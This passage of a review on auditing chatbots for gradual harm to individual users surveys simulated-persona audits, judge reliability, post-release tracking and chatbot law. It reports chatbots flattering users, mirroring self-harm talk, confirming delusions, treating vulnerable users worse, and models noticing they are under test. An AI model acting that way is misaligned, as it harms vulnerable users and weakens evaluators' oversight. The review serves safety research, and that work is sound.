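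Three mental health professionals helped design the scoring. To score timing, the researchers compared each piece of advice with the user's current state. Advice was premature if it urged long-term plans on someone who still needed calming down, and lagging if it offered only calming techniques to someone ready for more. To score omissions, they counted sessions that lacked the support clinicians would expect.

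The share of advice that was premature was 20.8% when users didn't return to the crisis and 14.9% when they did. Some mistimed advice would occur in any conversation, so the researchers also compared sessions about the crisis with calm stretches of the same conversations, leaving out moments of acute crisis. In the crisis sessions, 7.4% of the advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in the calm stretches. Premature advice was most common with users who were stuck.

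Only 1.8% of sessions contained advice that the clinicians' guide classed as unproductive. But when users didn't mention the crisis again, expected support was missing from 59% of sessions after suicidal thoughts, 61% after self-harm and 83% after anxiety. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan next steps. A test for harmful statements alone would have missed nearly all of these omissions.

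The personas also allowed matched comparisons. Among users with the same history and crisis, those who sounded upset got advice in 65% of the assistant's turns, compared with 69–73% for those with other tones. The advice to upset users was slightly better timed, so getting less of it wasn't simply worse treatment.

These results show how one assistant with memory responds as a user's situation changes. They don't show that it learned to do harm, because it received no reward and the crises and returns followed scripts it couldn't influence. The 1,584 personas come from only 22 people. If 2% of the population had some dangerous trait, there would be only a 36% chance that at least one of the 22 had it, and varying the personas' tone wouldn't add the trait. Min and colleagues warn that simulation is much better at showing what an AI system would do than what a person would do, and they didn't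 measure anybody's well-being.

### Audits with vulnerable personas

Other audits let the simulated user's state change in response to the conversation. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated children, teenagers and young adults who talked to an AI companion every day for 30 days. Each user had hidden variables such as separation anxiety, which could change by up to 0.2 a day on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model turned the numbers into an inner monologue, which another model used to play the user. The researchers tested six models on 24 kinds of risk, with high-, moderate- and low-vulnerability versions of each user.

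They conclude that short tests overestimate safety, because many conversations became less safe than they had been on the first day. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the average safety score so far is at least as high as the first day's score. By day 30, this share ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 55.6% for GPT-4o and averaged 47% across the six models. But the share is 100% on the first day by definition, and it would fall to around 50% even if scores only varied at random around a constant level, because about half of first-day scores would be above average. The result is therefore weak evidence of a decline, except perhaps for MiniMax-M2.5. Comparing average scores early and late in the month would be more informative.

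The comparison between personas is more useful. When simulated teenagers tested the boundaries of intimacy with the companion, all six models did worse with the moderately vulnerable persona than with either of the others, so a tester who included only extreme cases could miss the worst behaviour. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs don't. Eshuijs and colleagues similarly found that larger models are more careful when a user's vulnerability is stated openly.

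In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots behaved worse with the vulnerable users than with psychologically healthy users who wanted the same things, and their behaviour got worse as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

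The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to more. They took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, replaced the reply with a safer one, and continued both versions. The chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average in the edited version, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured.

In this audit, the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the results show what can go wrong rather than how often it does. The chatbots also had no memory of earlier conversations and ran without the consumer products' safeguards. By contrast, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested a consumer product, the companion app Replika, in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Replika frequently mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm, disordered eating and violent fantasies.

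### Do simulated users react like people?

The main objection to all these tests is that language models may imitate people poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start and rarely got angry. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

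For tests of personalisation, it matters more whether simulated users reproduce the differences between people than whether they match the average. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each person using that person's profile. As a group, the simulated people ranked the chatbots in the same order as the real ones. But they picked the same favourite as their real counterparts only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The real people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

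The simulated users also failed to reproduce the feedback between real users and the chatbot. When a real user became more flattering towards the chatbot, its next reply tended to be more sycophantic, but with simulated users it tended to be less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a spiral of mutual flattery that would develop with real people. The simulated users were also much more alike than real ones, especially in conversations about emotional well-being.

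Whether a chatbot learns to flatter depends on how people react when it disagrees with them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied this using real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users who replied objected to 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulator, GPT-6-luna, objected to 27.1% of each. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A chatbot that learned from this simulator's objections would have little incentive to flatter, but it might still learn to do so with real people.

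Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, but they objected far too often, up to 50% of the time after a challenge. Testers therefore need to check how accurately each simulator reproduces the reaction their test depends on.

Real people can also stop using a chatbot that annoys them, but the simulators in Huang's study rarely ended the conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes shopping simulations that were still not fully realistic when simulated customers were told to quit if they became too annoyed. Simulated users who never leave can cause a test to overstate harm, because a real person might leave before the harm builds up.

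### When matched twins stop matching

When a language model plays a user, it fills in details the persona leaves out, and those details can depend on the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. A difference in satisfaction with the two coaches could then come from the kind of man the model is playing instead of the coaching.

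To detect this, the researchers asked simulated users about things that a conversation shouldn't change, such as their race or political party. They measured the difference between the two conditions as

½ Σ |P(*z* | condition 1) − P(*z* | condition 2)|,

summed over all possible answers *z*. If 60% of users claim to support one of two parties after talking to one chatbot and 40% after talking to the other, the result is 0.2. A value near zero means that the two groups stayed alike, although small samples always produce some difference by chance.

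Most of the models tested showed substantial differences. Adding general details to the persona, such as income and education, sometimes increased these differences. Adding the user's answers to questions closely related to the experiment usually reduced them, but not for every model.

The same thing could happen with the gambling pairs. A model told to play someone who likes encouragement to gamble may also make that person poorer or less educated than the twin, and the chatbot might react to those differences instead. Asking both twins the same background questions would help reveal them.

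A simulated user can drift from its assigned persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) warns that a simulated beginner who starts to answer like an expert makes a test of a tutoring system meaningless. In a 60-session test, a tester could mistake this change for an effect of the system.

### What calibration can repair

Calibration means adjusting a simulator to match data from real people. It can correct how often simulated users do something without correcting when they do it. When Huang gave GPT-6-luna real users' replies from similar conversations, its overall rate of objections fell from 27% to about 24%, closer to the real rate. But it still objected as often to the chatbot's endorsements as to its challenges. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, produced a difference between the two similar to that among real users.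 It still objected too often to challenges it judged to be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found. It made some behaviour more realistic, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people didn't close the gap either. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a model trained to produce descriptions of users. The descriptions made simulations more realistic, and the paper reports that they also helped to reproduce the variety of a population and to tell users apart.

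Zhou and colleagues recommend calibrating the simulator on one set of human conversations and checking it on another. They also suggest having people repeat a subset of the simulated tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. Repeating tasks with people isn't possible for the most dangerous cases. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates users at risk of delusions, found failures similar to those psychologists had found by playing such users. Role-play by experts is a useful substitute, but it can't show how often real patients behave that way.

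Calibration also doesn't help with vulnerabilities that nobody thought to include. No tester would list favourite colour as a risk factor, but it was enough for one of the models that Williams and colleagues trained. Automated search can find some unexpected cases, as it did for Pulipaka and colleagues, but it is limited to what a language model can generate. Personas built from a large random sample of real histories would include traits that nobody had listed.

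A tester therefore learns more from a harmful result than from a clean one. If a system learns to encourage a simulated gambler, the tester knows that its learning process can produce that behaviour, but still has to find out whether any real people give similar feedback. If it doesn't, that may be because the simulated gambler gave the wrong feedback.

### Judges that err and models that notice the test

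A test with thousands of sessions needs a language model to score the replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared theirs with 27 clinicians. The correlation between the model's scores and a clinician's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. Scores from two judge models had a correlation of 0.91. These figures suggest that two models can agree closely with each other without agreeing as closely with experts, though they aren't directly comparable because the clinicians scored single replies and the models scored whole conversations.

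Judging whether a reply suits a particular person is harder still. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four model judges predicted whether real users would be satisfied with personalised research reports. Their predictions were no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Matched pairs cancel out a judge's errors if the judge is equally lenient with both users in a pair, but not if it becomes stricter whenever it reads that a user is vulnerable. Hiding the persona from the judge would prevent that, but the judge could then miss advice that is dangerous only for certain people. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, a gap that is easy to miss without knowing who the user is. A tester could instead have the judge score some identical replies with and without the persona, and ask clinicians about the cases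 where the scores differ.

The system may also recognise that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign of this in their conversations, but they used models from 2025 and earlier. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated computer environments, and most models considered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they were using were simulated. Simulated users may be easy to spot too. In the PRISM-X experiment, an automated grader gave real people's messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated users' messages 2.3. The chatbots were also more sycophantic with simulated users, but this could have happened without them suspecting a test, because the messages themselves were different.

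*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Testers can look for remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning and replies, or ask the model to tell test conversations from real ones. Both checks matter for the paired design because a model that recognised both twins as simulated might treat both well, and the pair would show no difference.

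## Checking individual users after release

After release, a provider has real users with real histories and can measure what happens to each of them, so it no longer has to rely on simulated users.

### Tracking each user and comparing the worst-affected

Phang and colleagues tracked individual heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. An automated classifier labelled each conversation for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each sign. The line was flat or falling for most people but rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the rise.

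A company could randomly leave memory off for some new users, since memory hasn't yet affected their habits, and compare their trends with those of new users who have it on. Phang and colleagues believe users should opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, which is fair but means the most dependent users might not take part.

The company could then report results for the worst-affected people alongside the mean. These results are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because even if people's trends differed only through random error, the worst 1% would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If people are randomly assigned to the two groups, chance should produce about the same extremes in both, so a difference between those extremes can indicate an effect of the system.

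Suppose memory worsens the trend by three standard deviations for 2% of users and does nothing to the rest. The mean worsens by only 0.06 standard deviations, the same as if memory had worsened every user's trend by that small amount. But if 1% of users without memory have a trend worse than some threshold, about 2.5% of users with memory would, compared with 1.2% if the effect were spread evenly. The company would know that memory harms some users, but not exactly which ones, because about two in five of those past the threshold would be past it even without memory.

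### Stopping a test that harms one group

Companies often check an A/B test while it is running and stop it if the new version is doing harm. The usual stopping rules depend only on the average effect. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a test on 2,000 people in which the new version harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the others. A standard rule with one check halfway through stopped the test less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was one standard deviation.

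Their alternative, CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously), needs three facts about each person so far: which version they got, some recorded traits, and their score on a measure of harm. The company also chooses an ordinary stopping rule and a number *δ*, the smallest harm it wants to detect. At each check, CLASH does the following:

1. For each person *i*, a machine-learning model estimates how much the new version harms people with the same traits, *τ*ᵢ, and the standard error of that estimate, *σ*ᵢ. The model leaves out person *i*'s own result, so that a result that was bad by chance doesn't raise that person's weight.
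2. The person gets the weight *w*ᵢ = 1 − Φ((*δ* − *τ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weight is roughly the probability that the new version harms people like them by more than *δ*.
3. The stopping rule compares the two versions again, counting each person according to their weight.

For example, let *δ* be 0.1. If the estimated harm to older users is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, each older user gets a weight of 0.98. If the estimated harm to younger users is zero with the same standard error, each younger user gets a weight of 0.31. Once more data reduces the standard error for younger users to 0.05, their weight falls to 0.02, and the rule compares the versions almost entirely among older users.

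Adam and colleagues replayed a technology company's 2022 test of a software update on 500,000 people in eight regions. The update made the user experience much worse in one region and slightly worse in three, had no significant effect in two, and improved it in the other two. With a check after every 20,000 people, CLASH would have stopped the test at 40,000, and so would a rule that checked only the worst region, chosen with advance knowledge of which one it was. The ordinary rule, which uses the average across all users, would also have detected the harm, but not until 60,000.

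A chatbot is a harder case because CLASH works best with a few recorded traits and performed poorly in a simulation with 500. A company would first have to reduce each user's history to a short list of traits. CLASH also can't stop a test over a harm that appears only after the test ends.

*Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes how LinkedIn has automated a similar check across its many A/B tests. The system sends an alert when a test greatly changes how equal certain groups are on a measure such as job applications. A second program can then search for other groups that responded differently, though it often finds none. Because the alert measures inequality and not harm, an update that cut everyone's job applications by the same percentage would not trigger it.

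### Published rates of distress and dependence

Companies have published some figures from real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of crisis or heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

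| What the company counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages or conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% of messages |
| ChatGPT: possible suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% of messages |
| ChatGPT: possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% of messages |
| Claude: severe potential to distort beliefs | Not reported | 0.076% of conversations |
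| Claude: severe potential to distort value judgements | Not reported | about 0.05% of conversations |
| Claude: severe potential to distort actions | Not reported | about 0.02% of conversations |
| Claude: user in a severely vulnerable state | Not reported | about 0.3% of conversations |

The share of users showing emotional attachment is five times the share of messages showing it, because one message is enough to count a user. The two suicide figures aren't directly comparable, because the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

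ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is more than 1.2 million people a week. A weekly figure doesn't show whether they are the same people each time. Over a year, 0.15% of users would be affected if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were always different people. Lasting dependence and a passing crisis would look the same in these figures.

The ChatGPT figures also describe users, not how ChatGPT affected them. OpenAI reports that a new model gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in such conversations. But it doesn't say how common those replies had been in real use, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people still get them.

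The Claude figures come closer to measuring the chatbot's behaviour. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked or were prophets, or told them what to write to a partner, message by message. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, but they also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people may not notice the harm or may never tell Claude about it.

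These are all rates per conversation, and the researchers did not follow users across conversations, so the figures don't show whether the roughly 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs came from about as many people or from far fewer.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall without any improvement for people asking about their relationships.

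Anthropic can count individual users. For a study of personal guidance, it took a million conversations and kept only those from unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops heavy users from dominating the result, but it also removes the repeated conversations that would show a person changing.

### Limiting what the system can learn

A company can also restrict the learning itself, so that it relies less on noticing harm afterwards. FABLE, for example, picks only from a list of permitted actions, and ratings can't change that list. This works well for clear-cut choices, such as whether to use health information when giving financial advice. It is less useful for a choice such as "reply warmly", because a warm reply can be honest or can flatter someone into a bad decision.

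Another restriction is to ban certain reward signals. In the Claude study, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, which is a reason to be wary of thumbs-up ratings in personal conversations. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Asking people for a rating later would therefore not catch every harm.

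Adding other goals to the reward may remove the incentive to do harm without creating an incentive to avoid it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies for Anthropic's training and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. For each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, they generated up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Banning one reward can also fail if a similar one remains. If a company stops rewarding time spent but still rewards return visits, the system may learn much the same behaviour.

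The last restriction is to let users inspect and erase what the system has stored about them. This works best when the memory is text, because deleting a note keeps it out of later prompts. Deleting the note would not undo what a shared model had already learned from that user's ratings. This restriction also relies on users noticing a problem, and most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

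### Finding harm means examining someone's records

To tell whether a chatbot is gradually harming one person, a company has to link that person's conversations. Those conversations may be the most private records the company holds, and people might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew someone was checking.

Anthropic's usual approach gives up the link to protect privacy. A model answers questions about each conversation, and researchers see only broad categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use this system in spring 2026 and found that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic also acknowledges that its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying harm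 at the level of users.

Phang and colleagues used classifiers to label the text without human readers. They stored only the labels, each linked to an internal user identifier. This is enough to calculate a trend for each person, though a label such as "emotionally dependent" is itself sensitive.

OpenAI now goes further for the most serious risks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", short notes about signs of suicide, self-harm or violence that ChatGPT can use in a person's later conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory. In its own difficult tests across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. They help ChatGPT notice danger that a user brings to it, but they are not designed to detect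 that ChatGPT has itself been making someone worse.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user might need support. Errors matter much more when a company acts on one person's record than when it publishes a percentage. Suppose 700 people in a million are in crisis, and a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,700 people, about 1,000 of whom would not be in crisis.

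### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two bans that could apply to a chatbot that harms particular users. The first prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The second prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour in this way even if that was not their objective, and harm to one person can be enough. But the second ban lists only certain vulnerabilities, and a tendency to trust chatbots too much doesn't obviously fit, nor does either ban require companies to test for the harm.

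The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, and keep monitoring those models after release. The code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions personalised targeting and conversations with several turns, but it is about manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company could follow the code without tracking how individual users change.

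Several U.S. states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

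From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued, but not how many people received them. The reports can't include personal information, but a count of distinct people wouldn't need any. The law doesn't require testing over time or by user. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required regular independent audits with public summaries, but the final law does not.

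New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires safety protocols for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon and Washington have gone further by regulating how chatbots keep people engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both laws take effect in January 2027. Washington's *ESHB 2225* requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship between a chatbot and a minor.

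Washington's rule comes closest to limiting what a chatbot may learn, since a system rewarded for long conversations could discover such techniques by itself. An operator might have to follow users over time to know whether this was happening, but the rule requires preventive measures without prescribing a test.
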